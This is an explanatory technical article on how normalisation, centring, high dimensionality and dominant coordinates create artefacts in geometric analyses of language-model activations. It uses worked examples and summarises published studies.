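# Normalisation, projection and visualisation artefacts in geometric analyses of neural representations

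## What a geometric analysis measures, and why high-dimensional space misleads

A neural network turns every input into lists of numbers, one list at each layer. In a large language model, a list may have several thousand entries for every token (a word or part of a word). Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. They describe what the network has learned by the geometry of these points: which ones are close together, which directions are at right angles, how a path from point to point bends, and what shape a group of points forms in a plot. This work is a branch of interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs.

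Geometric analyses can lead to ambitious conclusions. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, followed language models through written logical arguments and described the reasoning as a smooth flow whose direction depends on the logic. They took this as evidence against the "stochastic parrot" view, on which such models recombine text without understanding it. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) proposes measuring a computation's complexity by the average bending of its path through the layers. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Google's open model Gemma 2 27B and found that their main axis runs from unpleasant to pleasant, much as human ratings of the same words do.

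Geometry of this kind can be part of how a model works. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text along low-dimensional curves, and they checked the finding by intervening on the model's internal state. But random vectors also give right angles and regular shapes, and processing the data before analysis can add more. These claims are hard to judge without knowing what random data look like after the same processing.

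### Vectors, angles and paths

An activation vector is the list of numbers a network produces at one layer for one input or token. Suppose each layer produces only two numbers, and three inputs give the activation vectors a = (3, 4), b = (6, 8) and c = (12, 9).

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norms of a, b and c are 5, 10 and 15. The Euclidean distance between two points is the norm of their difference, so a and b are 5 apart, while a and c are about 10.3 apart. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, which for a and c is 3 × 12 + 4 × 9 = 72. Dividing the dot product by both norms gives the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (at right angles, or orthogonal) to 1 (same direction). The cosine similarity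 is 72/75 = 0.96 for a and c, an angle of about 16 degrees, and exactly 1 for a and b.

So a and b are identical by one measure and 5 apart by the other. L2 normalisation removes this difference by dividing each vector by its norm, which turns both into (0.6, 0.8).

Centring subtracts the dataset's mean vector from every vector in it. The mean here is (7, 7), so the centred vectors a, b and c are (−4, −3), (−1, 1) and (5, 2). The distances between the points are unchanged, but the cosine between a and c falls from 0.96 to −0.97, and the cosine between a and b falls from 1 to 0.14. The cosines change because cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, and centring moves the origin relative to the points.

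A trajectory is an ordered series of activation vectors, taken across tokens, reasoning steps, layers or stages of training. If a trajectory passes through a, b and c in that order, its two steps are (3, 4) and (6, 1), and it turns by 44 degrees at b. Researchers often report this turning angle as the trajectory's curvature.

### From the network to the plot

A researcher typically chooses vectors, normalises them, measures some property of them, projects them into a few dimensions, plots them and compares the result with a null. A null is a dataset constructed to lack the claimed structure and analysed in the same way.

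The first stage involves many decisions. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* records vectors at six places in every block, two in the residual stream and four inside the block. For LLaMA-7B, each vector has 4,096 entries, which the analysis cuts to 512 before plotting. It often leaves out the first token of each text, because the vectors there have such large norms that they would hide the arrangement of the others.

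Hollowell's emotion study, which follows the design of earlier work on another model, shows how many processing steps can separate a network's activations from the final plot. It starts with 205,200 short stories, 1,200 for each emotion. For each story, it averages the residual stream from the 50th token onward. It then averages over the stories for each emotion and centres the results by subtracting the mean over all emotions. Next it removes the directions that account for half the variance in emotionally neutral dialogues. After these steps, it computes cosines between emotions and applies principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions of greatest variance. The first two directions hold 26.7 and 13.4 per cent of the variance. Finally, the study compares the emotions' positions along these two directions with human ratings.

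### Random directions are nearly orthogonal

Intuition about angles comes from two and three dimensions, and it fails in 4,096 dimensions. If two unit vectors point in independent random directions in d dimensions, we can rotate the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis, because no direction is special. The cosine between the vectors is then the first entry of the second vector. That entry is as likely to be positive as negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of the second vector's d entries add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same expected value, so each expected value is 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d.

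The cosine similarity between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.022 for d = 2,048 and 0.016 for d = 4,096. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the same calculation for vectors with 384 entries and gets 0.051, a spread of about 2.9 degrees around a right angle. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that if one vector points to the north pole of a high-dimensional sphere, almost the whole surface lies close to the equator.

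*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the full distribution of the cosine z for random pairs. Its density is proportional to (1 − z²) raised to the power (d − 3)/2. In three dimensions the power is zero, so every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely. At d = 768 the power is 382.5, and more than 99.7 per cent of random pairs have a cosine between −0.108 and 0.108.

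Unrelated vectors in high-dimensional space usually have a cosine near zero, so orthogonality alone is no evidence that a network keeps two concepts apart. A cosine that looks small may also be far from what chance would produce. For example, at d = 2,048, a cosine of 0.2 is nine standard deviations from zero for random vectors.

The derivation assumes that all directions are equally likely, which is seldom true of activation vectors. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) states the result only for vectors with mean zero, as they have after centring. Unequal variances also matter. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports that a single coordinate holds 59 per cent of the variance of the residual stream in a model of the Qwen family. For random directions drawn with the same covariance as the activations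 and projected onto the subspace under study, the 95th percentile of their cosines was 0.995 in that model and 0.26 in OLMo-3, which has no such dominant coordinate. The 1/√d baseline is therefore right for noise with no preferred direction but can be far too low for a real model.

### Distances between random points are nearly equal

Suppose a random point has d coordinates drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared norm is a sum of d squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). Taking the square root gives a norm of about √d and divides the standard deviation by about 2√d, leaving a spread of about 0.7 that does not depend on d. *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021) proves a version of this that holds in every dimension, with the variance of the norm at most 2.

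Distances between points likewise vary little. If Y is a second such point, each coordinate of X − Y has variance 2, so the distance between the points is about √(2d), with a standard deviation of about 1. At d = 4,096, the points all lie about 64 from the origin and about 90.5 from one another. Among a thousand such points, the nearest neighbour of a typical point is about 88 away and the farthest point about 93. Being nearest therefore means very little, but a clustering or plotting method will still use the nearest neighbour.

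| Dimensions d | Standard deviation of the cosine | Spread of the angle around 90° | Spread of distances, as a share of the mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.577 | 39° | 42% |
| 384 | 0.051 | 2.9° | 3.6% |
| 768 | 0.036 | 2.1° | 2.6% |
| 2,048 | 0.022 | 1.3° | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.9° | 1.1% |

### A few random points form a simplex

Three points at equal distances form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. Both are examples of a regular simplex, a set of points in which every pair is the same distance apart. Random points in high dimensions are nearly equidistant, so a modest number of them forms a nearly regular simplex simply because there are many dimensions. *Peter Hall's work on high-dimensional data and classification* (2016) credits this result to a 2005 paper by the statisticians Hall, Marron and Neeman. The data need not be normally distributed,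 but according to *Exact distribution-free tests of spherical symmetry applicable to high dimensional data* (2024), the measured variables must satisfy certain conditions on their moments and depend only weakly on one another.

Every point of the set is also a corner, meaning that it is not a weighted average of the others. On a sheet of paper, most of a hundred random points lie inside the outline of the rest and so are weighted averages of them, but in high dimensions this practically never happens. At d = 4,096, any one of the random points above extends 64 units in its own direction. The others are nearly orthogonal to it, so they extend only about 1 unit either way along that direction. A weighted average cannot extend further than the furthest point in it, so at least one other point would have to lie 64 standard deviations out to enclose the first. *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI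 Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016) proves the general statement for points drawn uniformly from a ball, and *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) adds that the number of points for which it holds grows at least exponentially with the dimension. L2 normalisation makes the property trivial, because distinct points on a sphere are all corners in any number of dimensions.

A simplex in a plot of concepts is therefore weak evidence about the concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that, after whitening (a linear change of coordinates that equalises the variance in all directions), animal categories form simplices, but so do made-up categories that group "toaster" with "penguin".

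### What counts as an artefact

An artefact is a feature of a result that comes from the method of analysis, so it also appears in the null. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, with all its weights set at random, and looks for signs of sentiment in the activation vectors for 300 sentences from film reviews. Several principal components correlated with sentiment at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and a simple classifier trained on the vectors predicted sentiment with some success.

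These two results mislead in different ways. The correlations are spurious. With so many layers and components to test, some will pass the threshold by chance, and the authors expect a correction for multiple comparisons to remove them. The classifier may well have found a real pattern, because even a random network passes on information about which words a sentence contains, and words carry sentiment. But this network had learned nothing, so it would be a mistake to attribute the classifier's success to learning in the network.

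A wrong explanation for a real pattern is hard to catch, because more data and stricter significance tests only confirm the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) examines how the shape of a model's trajectory varies with problem difficulty in programming, mathematics and logical satisfiability puzzles. The shape of the raw trajectories varies mostly with output length. Once a regression removes the part that length predicts, the relation between difficulty and geometry changes sign in all three domains, so the raw correlation, though reproducible, would have led to the opposite conclusion.

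A null model can rule out an explanation only if it preserves the features that explanation relies on. This problem arises in neuroscience, where smooth signals in simultaneous recordings from many neurons can look like coordinated rotations. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* tests for rotation against surrogate data with the same means and correlations as the real recordings, so rotation passes only if it is stronger than those simpler features would produce.

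The control in Zhou and colleagues' study of reasoning shows the same dependence. They took the difference between successive activation vectors as the direction of each reasoning step. In the model Qwen3 0.6B, arguments with the same logical form had a mean cosine of 0.17 between their steps, compared with 0.07 for arguments on the same topic and 0.08 for arguments in the same language. When they shuffled the order of the steps, the figure for logical form fell to 0.02. The drop shows that the pattern depends on the order of the steps, but not that it comes from logic. All versions of an argument came from one template, so their matching steps may also share a length or an "if … then" phrasing, and shuffling breaks those matches too.

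*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) reports that the main axis of the emotion vectors correlates with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.71 to 0.78 in six Gemma 2 models. Permutation tests with 5,000 random shuffles rule out chance in every model. As a second null, the study repeats the analysis on the embedding table, the fixed list of starting vectors that a model looks up for each token before any layer runs. The correlation there is already 0.48 to 0.51, so a good part of the axis comes from the words in the stories, and the layers strengthen it. The correlation for arousal, the difference between calm and excited emotions, starts much lower. In the 27B base model, it rises from 0.18 in the embedding table to 0.67 two-thirds of the way through the network. The earlier study did not count the arousal result as replicated,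 because it did not hold up in smaller sets of emotions or in earlier layers.

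## Deciding whether to L2-normalise, and what that does to distances

L2 normalisation divides each activation vector x by its Euclidean norm ‖x‖, which places every vector on the unit sphere. Cosine similarity includes this step implicitly. Normalising can create or remove a result because it makes distances depend only on the angles between vectors, and no longer on their norms.

### The distance between two normalised vectors

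For two vectors x and y at an angle θ, the squared distance is

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2‖x‖‖y‖ cos θ.

Adding and subtracting 2‖x‖‖y‖ puts this in a more useful form:

‖x − y‖² = (‖x‖ − ‖y‖)² + 2‖x‖‖y‖(1 − cos θ).

The squared Euclidean distance between vectors x and y is (‖x‖ − ‖y‖)² + 2‖x‖‖y‖(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. The second term depends on the angle, but it also grows with both norms. L2-normalisation sets both norms to 1, so the first term vanishes and the squared distance becomes 2(1 − cos θ). The distance then ranges from 0, for vectors in the same direction, to 2, for vectors in opposite directions.

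After L2-normalisation, orthogonal vectors are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Independent random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so their distances after normalisation are all close to this value, with a standard deviation of 0.011 at d = 4,096. Noise would therefore produce the same average distance as normalised activation vectors that are 1.41 apart on average.

Two vectors that point in the same direction, with norms 10 and 100, are 90 apart before L2-normalisation and 0 apart after it. Two vectors of norm 100 at an angle of 60 degrees are 100 apart before normalisation and 1 apart after it. The raw distances, 90 and 100, are similar, although the first pair differs only in length and the second only in direction.

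*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) points out that the cosine distance between two unit vectors, 1 − cos θ, is half their squared Euclidean distance. After L2-normalisation, methods that depend only on the order of distances, such as nearest-neighbour search, therefore give the same answer with cosine or Euclidean distance.

On raw vectors, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can disagree. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) assigns the phrase "cancer therapy" the vector (1, 0), "tumor treatment" (0.8, 0.6) and "weather forecast" (0, 1). If we multiply the second vector by five, its cosine with the first is still 0.8, but its distance from the first rises from 0.63 to 4.24. "Weather forecast", at a distance of 1.41, is then closer to "cancer therapy" than "tumor treatment" is.

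### Raw distances grow with depth

A transformer block adds its output to the residual stream, so the norm of the stream tends to grow. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if each of L layers contributes an independent random vector of norm 1, the expected squared norm of the sum is L, because the cross terms average to zero. The norm is then about √L, which is 2 after four layers and 8 after 64. Growth in trained models is often much faster. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) describes increases of several orders of magnitude between the input embeddings and the final layers.

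Raw distances are not comparable across layers when the norms of the vectors change from layer to layer. Suppose two prompts give vectors that are 60 degrees apart at every layer, and both vectors have norm 10 at an early layer and norm 100 at a late one. The distance between them rises from 10 to 100 while the angle stays the same. A researcher who looked only at distances might conclude that the network separates the two prompts.

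*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) reports much the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The study ran 10,000 prompts through each model and recorded the last token's vector at every layer. Norms and distances to near neighbours both grew through the layers. The mean cosine between prompts hardly changed, staying around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia, whose vectors are strongly anisotropic (even unrelated ones point in similar directions). At a fixed cosine, the distance between two vectors of equal norm is proportional to that norm (1.26 times the norm for a cosine of 0.2, and 0.63 times for 0.8), so longer vectors alone would push typical prompts apart.

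Norm growth does not explain everything in these data. Schulte and Rügamer estimated intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of points, from ratios of neighbour distances. Scaling all the points by the same factor leaves these ratios unchanged. The estimates still rose in the early layers, so the shape of the cloud must have changed as well as its size. Schulte and Rügamer connect the rise with variance spreading across more directions. They left the last layer out of most of their plots because a final LayerNorm (a normalisation step inside the network) drastically alters its vectors. A plot of distance against depth that includes this layer may show a sudden jump or drop there for the same reason.

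*Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* (2026) compared meaningful prompts, unrelated prompts and prompts made of random tokens. Raw distances generally grew with depth in all three groups, which the study attributes mainly to norm growth shared by the groups. Because distances also grew for the random-token prompts, which serve as a null, this growth is not evidence that the model is processing a text's meaning.

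Differences between topics became visible when the same study used centred cosine distance, which subtracts the mean vector before comparing directions. This measure also removes the norms, so comparing it with raw distance does not show how much each removal contributed.

Raw distances are also hard to compare between models. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) found that norms differ so much between LLaMA, DeepSeek and Gemma models that it advises against comparing their absolute values. It also measured drift, the change in the vector from one token to the next, and concluded that Gemma transforms its internal state much more aggressively than LLaMA. But drift is a raw distance, so a model with longer vectors will show more of it even when its directions change no faster. The conclusion would need a check on normalised vectors.

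### The case for discarding the norm

The best reason to discard the norm is that the network mostly discards it too. In the usual "pre-norm" design, each block normalises a copy of the residual stream before computing anything from it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that the block's output therefore depends far more on the vector's direction than on its scale.

The two common forms of this step are LayerNorm and RMSNorm. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) describes LayerNorm in three steps. LayerNorm first removes the vector's component along the uniform vector (1, 1, …, 1), which is the same as subtracting the mean from every entry. It then divides the result by its norm and multiplies by √d.

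Subtracting the average entry, 3, from the vector (1, 2, 6) gives (−2, −1, 3), which has a norm of 3.74. Dividing by the norm and multiplying by √3 gives (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). The vector (10, 20, 60) gives the same output. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and turns both vectors into (0.27, 0.54, 1.62), which is L2 normalisation followed by multiplication by √3.

The subtraction makes little difference. Gupta and colleagues passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models and measured the angle between the activation vectors and the uniform vector. In every model except GPT-2 XL, the average was about 90 degrees, as expected for a random direction. The activations had almost no component along the uniform vector to remove, so plain L2 normalisation approximates either method well up to this point.

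Both methods then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, and LayerNorm also adds a learned shift. According to *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (Riechers, 2024), the gain stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. This changes angles. With gains of 1 and 3, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 3), and the angle between them grows from 45 to 72 degrees. An analysis of what a particular block receives should therefore apply that block's normalisation, including the gain.

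Experimental evidence supports prioritising direction, at least late in the network. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) tested whether nearby vectors lead to similar next-token predictions, using Wikipedia passages and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For vectors taken from different tokens, smaller angles were associated with more similar predictions in roughly the last third of the layers, while Euclidean distance had no stable relation to prediction similarity. When every vector came from the same token, a full stop, both measures were related to prediction similarity.

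Haim and McNamee also tested how changing the vectors affected the models' answers. The prompts were sums such as "Two months from March is". In the late layers, turning the last token's vector towards the average direction for a different answer, while keeping its norm, moved the model towards that answer. Changing only the norm had almost no effect at any layer.

### The case for keeping it

A block computes from a normalised copy of the residual stream vector but adds its output to the original, so an output of a given size turns the stream less when the original's norm is larger. Adding a vector of norm 5 at right angles turns a vector of norm 10 by 27 degrees, but a vector of norm 100 by only 3 degrees. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that in Llama 3.1 70B the size of a layer's contribution relative to the stream drops sharply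 around the middle of the network and recovers only in the last few layers. L2-normalising the stream vectors preserves the angles of the resulting smaller turns but removes the norms needed to explain them.

Researchers disagree about why norms grow. Csordás and colleagues treat the growth as an expected consequence of adding outputs. Srivastava and Kanan studied 16 models and argue that it reflects a code for depth, because the gain vectors grow and rotate systematically from layer to layer. Even if they are right, a scale factor shared by a whole layer cannot distinguish one input from another, so removing it loses no information needed to compare inputs within that layer. But L2-normalising each vector also removes differences in norm between inputs at the same layer, and Haim and McNamee conclude that these differences carry information about the token and its context.

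Some models encode most of the relevant information in the norm. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) trained versions of E5, a model that turns texts into vectors for search, to rank documents by dot product. The version with E5's usual normalisation layer scored 0.940 on a 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality. Without that layer, it scored 0.944 by dot product but 0.227 by cosine on the same vectors. This is an extreme case, which the study regards as a failure of training, but it shows that the right similarity measure depends on the one used in training. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* likewise limits its defence to vectors normalised during training, leaving out models trained with the dot product.

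### Do activation vectors lie near a sphere?

If all the vectors at a layer had nearly the same norm, normalising would change little beyond the scale. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured how much the norms vary in seven models and ten collections of text, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the norms divided by their mean). The figures below are from three-quarters of the way through each network, averaged over the ten collections.

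| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 12.5% | 140.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 89.6% | 126.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 15.4% | 365.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 15.7% | 149.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 11.0% | 478.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 13.7% | 220.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 21.1% | 99.6% |

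The norms of the normally distributed random points in the previous section have a coefficient of variation of 1.1 per cent at d = 4,096. The last prompt tokens of the Llama and Qwen models lie in a shell several times thicker than that, though still fairly thin. Gemma's do not lie near a sphere, and the coefficient of variation of their norms ranges from 17 per cent on biomedical questions to 88 per cent on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that the cause is the extra normalisation Gemma applies after each sublayer.

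The very large figures for all prompt tokens come mainly from the start of the prompt, where the first token can have an enormous norm. If 99 tokens have norm 10 and the first has norm 500, the coefficient of variation is 327 per cent, although 99 of the 100 vectors lie exactly on a sphere. The choice of tokens therefore strongly affects whether activations look spherical.

Aparin and Gaintseva then tested whether norms carry information about concepts. They trained linear classifiers (probes) to detect truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment (the last in two datasets) from raw vectors, normalised vectors or the norm alone. For sentiment in SST-2 film reviews, the probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 92.5 per cent accurate with raw vectors, 92.4 per cent with normalised vectors and 53.4 per cent with the norm alone. In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, normalising changed accuracy by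 less than one percentage point, and probes using the norm alone were 45 to 58 per cent accurate. This held for Gemma too, so norms can vary widely without carrying information about the concept under study.

These results are good evidence that normalising is safe for concepts of this kind, but the norm can still affect how well a model predicts text. The same study steered the models by rotating their activation vectors towards a concept. At the strongest setting, where the cosine with the concept's direction was 0.7, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) rose to 152 times its normal level when the norm stayed fixed, and to 84 times when the norm was 20 per cent larger. Success at the steering task differed by less than two percentage points between the two norms.

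### Centring and normalising do not commute

Many analyses both centre and normalise, and the order matters. The vectors a = (3, 4), b = (6, 8) and c = (12, 9) from the previous section have mean (7, 7), and a and b point in the same direction.

The result depends on whether the vectors are centred or L2-normalised first. For the vectors (3, 4), (6, 8) and (12, 9), centring first gives (−4, −3), (−1, 1) and (5, 2), which normalise to (−0.80, −0.60), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0.93, 0.37). Normalising first gives (0.6, 0.8) for the first two vectors and (0.8, 0.6) for the third. Subtracting their mean, (0.67, 0.73), leaves (−0.07, 0.07) for the first two and (0.13, −0.13) for the third.

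| Order | Cosine of a and b | Distance of a and b | Final norms | Final mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, then normalise | 0.14 | 1.31 | 1, 1, 1 | (−0.19, 0.16) |
| Normalise, then centre | 1 | 0 | 0.09, 0.09, 0.19 | (0, 0) |

Before any processing, the vectors a and b differ only in norm, so normalising first makes them identical. Centring first instead turns the difference in norm into a difference in direction, which later normalisation cannot undo, and the vectors end up 82 degrees apart. A researcher who centres and then normalises therefore cannot rule out norms as the explanation for a result.

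The order also affects the mean. If nine vectors have norm 10 and a tenth has norm 1,000, the tenth contributes a vector of norm 100 to the mean, while the other nine together contribute one of norm at most 9. Haim and McNamee normalised their vectors before averaging so that norms would not influence the average directions. They also normalised before measuring how variance spreads across directions, because a few long vectors can dominate such a measure and, in PCA, the first component.

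Neither order delivers both properties. Centring last leaves unequal norms, and normalising last leaves a mean that is no longer zero.

### Short vectors magnify noise

Normalisation gives every vector the same length, even those that are mostly noise. If each measured vector contains a random error of norm 1, then in high dimensions that error is nearly orthogonal to the signal, and it rotates a signal of norm r by about arctan(1/r).

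| Norm of the signal | Turn caused by the error | Displacement after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6° | 0.01 |
| 10 | 5.7° | 0.10 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 1.34 |

The error displaces every vector by the same amount before normalisation, but afterwards it hardly moves the long vectors and leaves the shortest almost as far from their true positions as unrelated random vectors would be.

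Centring produces short vectors whenever an input lies close to the average. In the example above, it shrinks b from a norm of 10 to 1.41. An error that moves b from (6, 8) to (7, 8) turns the raw vector by 4 degrees. With the mean held at (7, 7), the same error moves the centred vector from (−1, 1) to (0, 1), turning it by 45 degrees. Subtracting one activation vector from the next also produces short vectors whose directions are sensitive to error when the two are close together, which matters for measures of curvature.

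LayerNorm partly guards against overstretching very short vectors. Riechers explains that it adds a small constant, 0.00001 by default, to the variance of a vector's entries before dividing, so these vectors stay inside the ellipsoid instead of being stretched to its surface. A vector whose entries have a variance equal to that constant comes out at 71 per cent of full length. Plain L2 normalisation has no such constant, but a researcher can set a minimum norm and report how many vectors fall below it and whether the result holds without them.

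### Which version suits which claim

Researchers should normalise when the claim is about direction and keep the norms when it is about size or distance travelled. Running the analysis both ways takes little extra work. If a pattern disappears after normalisation, it was caused by differences in norm and should be reported that way.

| Claim | Suitable version |
|---|---|
| Two inputs at one layer have similar content | L2-normalised vectors, or equivalently cosine similarity |
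| Inputs move apart as depth increases | Raw distances divided by each layer's mean norm, with the norms plotted alongside |
| One group of inputs has stronger activations than another | Raw norms, with the first token analysed separately |
| Directions form clusters or axes, whatever the norms | Normalise, then centre |
| Inputs deviate from the dataset's average in similar ways | Centre, then normalise, with a check on short vectors and on norms |
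| A particular block receives similar inputs | The block's own LayerNorm or RMSNorm, with its learned gain |
| A search model treats two texts as similar | The similarity measure used to train the model |

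## Reading cosine similarities: shared offsets and oversized coordinates

L2 normalisation does not remove a component that all the vectors share. That component can push cosine similarities close to 1, even for unrelated inputs.

The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) share the offset (10, 0, 0). Their dot product is 100 and each has a squared norm of 101, so their cosine similarity is 100/101 ≈ 0.99. Subtracting the offset leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are orthogonal, so their cosine similarity is 0.

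More generally, suppose two vectors share an offset of norm m, and the remainder of each has norm r and is orthogonal to the offset. If the cosine between the remainders is c, the cosine between the full vectors is

(m² + r²c) / (m² + r²).

In high dimensions, the cosine c between unrelated remainders is near 0, so an offset only three times as long as the remainders gives a full cosine of about 0.9. With an offset of length m = 10 and remainders of length r = 1, the full cosine ranges only from 0.98, when the remainders are opposite, to 1, when they are identical.

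The offset of real activations is unknown, so researchers estimate it with the dataset mean, which takes many vectors to do well. Centring the two vectors above on their own mean makes them exact opposites, with a cosine of −1. For n vectors with orthogonal remainders of equal norm, centring gives every pair a cosine of −1/(n − 1), which is negligible for a thousand vectors but −0.11 for ten.

### The baseline for unrelated pairs

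In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh proposed measuring a model's anisotropy as the mean cosine similarity between randomly chosen pairs of its vectors. This mean is the baseline for reading any other cosine from the same model. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports means, for sentences in ten languages, of 0.86 in BLOOM-560M, 0.90 in XGLM-4.5B, 0.95 in BLOOM-7.1B and 0.99 in OPT-6.7B, Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B. A cosine of 0.9 is therefore typical of unrelated inputs in XGLM-4.5B and low even for unrelated inputs in Qwen3-8B. The mean was about 0.2 in the Llama and Mistral models that Schulte and Rügamer tested, so a cosine of 0.9 would be striking there.

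The random pairs should match the pairs under study in layer, token position and method of averaging. Schulte and Rügamer compared different prompts and found a baseline that stayed flat across layers. An earlier study of Llama found that cosines rose with depth, but Schulte and Rügamer point out that it compared tokens within one prompt, where shared context makes the vectors more alike. Token position can matter even more. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the mean cosine was above 0.99 between tokens in first position and 0.62 between tokens elsewhere.

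The baseline also needs a standard deviation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) counts a cosine below −0.1 between the contributions of adjacent layers in a Llama model as a correction. To check this cutoff, the study computed the same cosines between contributions from different tokens. The mean was −0.004 and the standard deviation was 0.033, so the cutoff is about three standard deviations below the mean. The standard deviation is twice the 0.016 expected for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, because each layer's contributions lie mostly within about 500 to 800 dimensions.

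Vectors can carry information even when the baseline cosine is very high. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) studied Mamba-130M, a language model that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. The final states for unrelated sentences had a mean cosine of 0.9999. A classifier trained on these states to recognise grammatical sentences gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences. But a classifier trained on the same kind of state was 79 per cent accurate on the sentiment of film reviews, so the states do differ with content. Wagh and Singh also tested averaged token vectors from RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, on a sentence-similarity benchmark. The mean cosine was 0.98, but the cosines still had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human ratings.

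### One coordinate can outweigh the rest

The cosine between u and v is the sum of uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖) over all coordinates i. Suppose every vector has 1,000 entries, the first always 100 and each of the others +1 or −1 at random. Every vector then has a squared norm of 10,999, so the first coordinate contributes 10,000/10,999 ≈ 0.91 to every cosine. The other 999 together contribute 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.003.

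A constant coordinate of this kind raises all the cosines, but the other coordinates still determine their order. If the first entry is instead 100 for half the inputs and −100 for the rest, the cosines are all close to 0.91 or −0.91 and average about 0, so anisotropy is near zero even though a single coordinate determines which inputs look similar. The contributions of the largest coordinates, and how much they vary, are therefore worth reporting alongside the mean cosine.

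Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found such coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa. Coordinate 557 held the minimum value in 97 per cent of BERT's vectors, and coordinate 588 held the maximum value in every RoBERTa vector. Setting the outlying coordinates to zero made both vector spaces nearly isotropic and raised the rank correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity from 0.59 to 0.63 for BERT and from 0.57 to 0.61 for RoBERTa.

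Timkey and van Schijndel then measured how much each coordinate contributed to the mean cosine similarity in four transformers, using 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia. They called the dominant coordinates "rogue dimensions". The table shows results for the most anisotropic layer of each transformer, with two older word-embedding methods for comparison.

| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from the largest coordinate |
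|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% |

These coordinates often determined the order of the cosines too. Removing one coordinate from BERT's layer 11 produced cosines that explained only 5 per cent of the variance in the original ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 82 per cent after removing one coordinate and 23 per cent after removing three.

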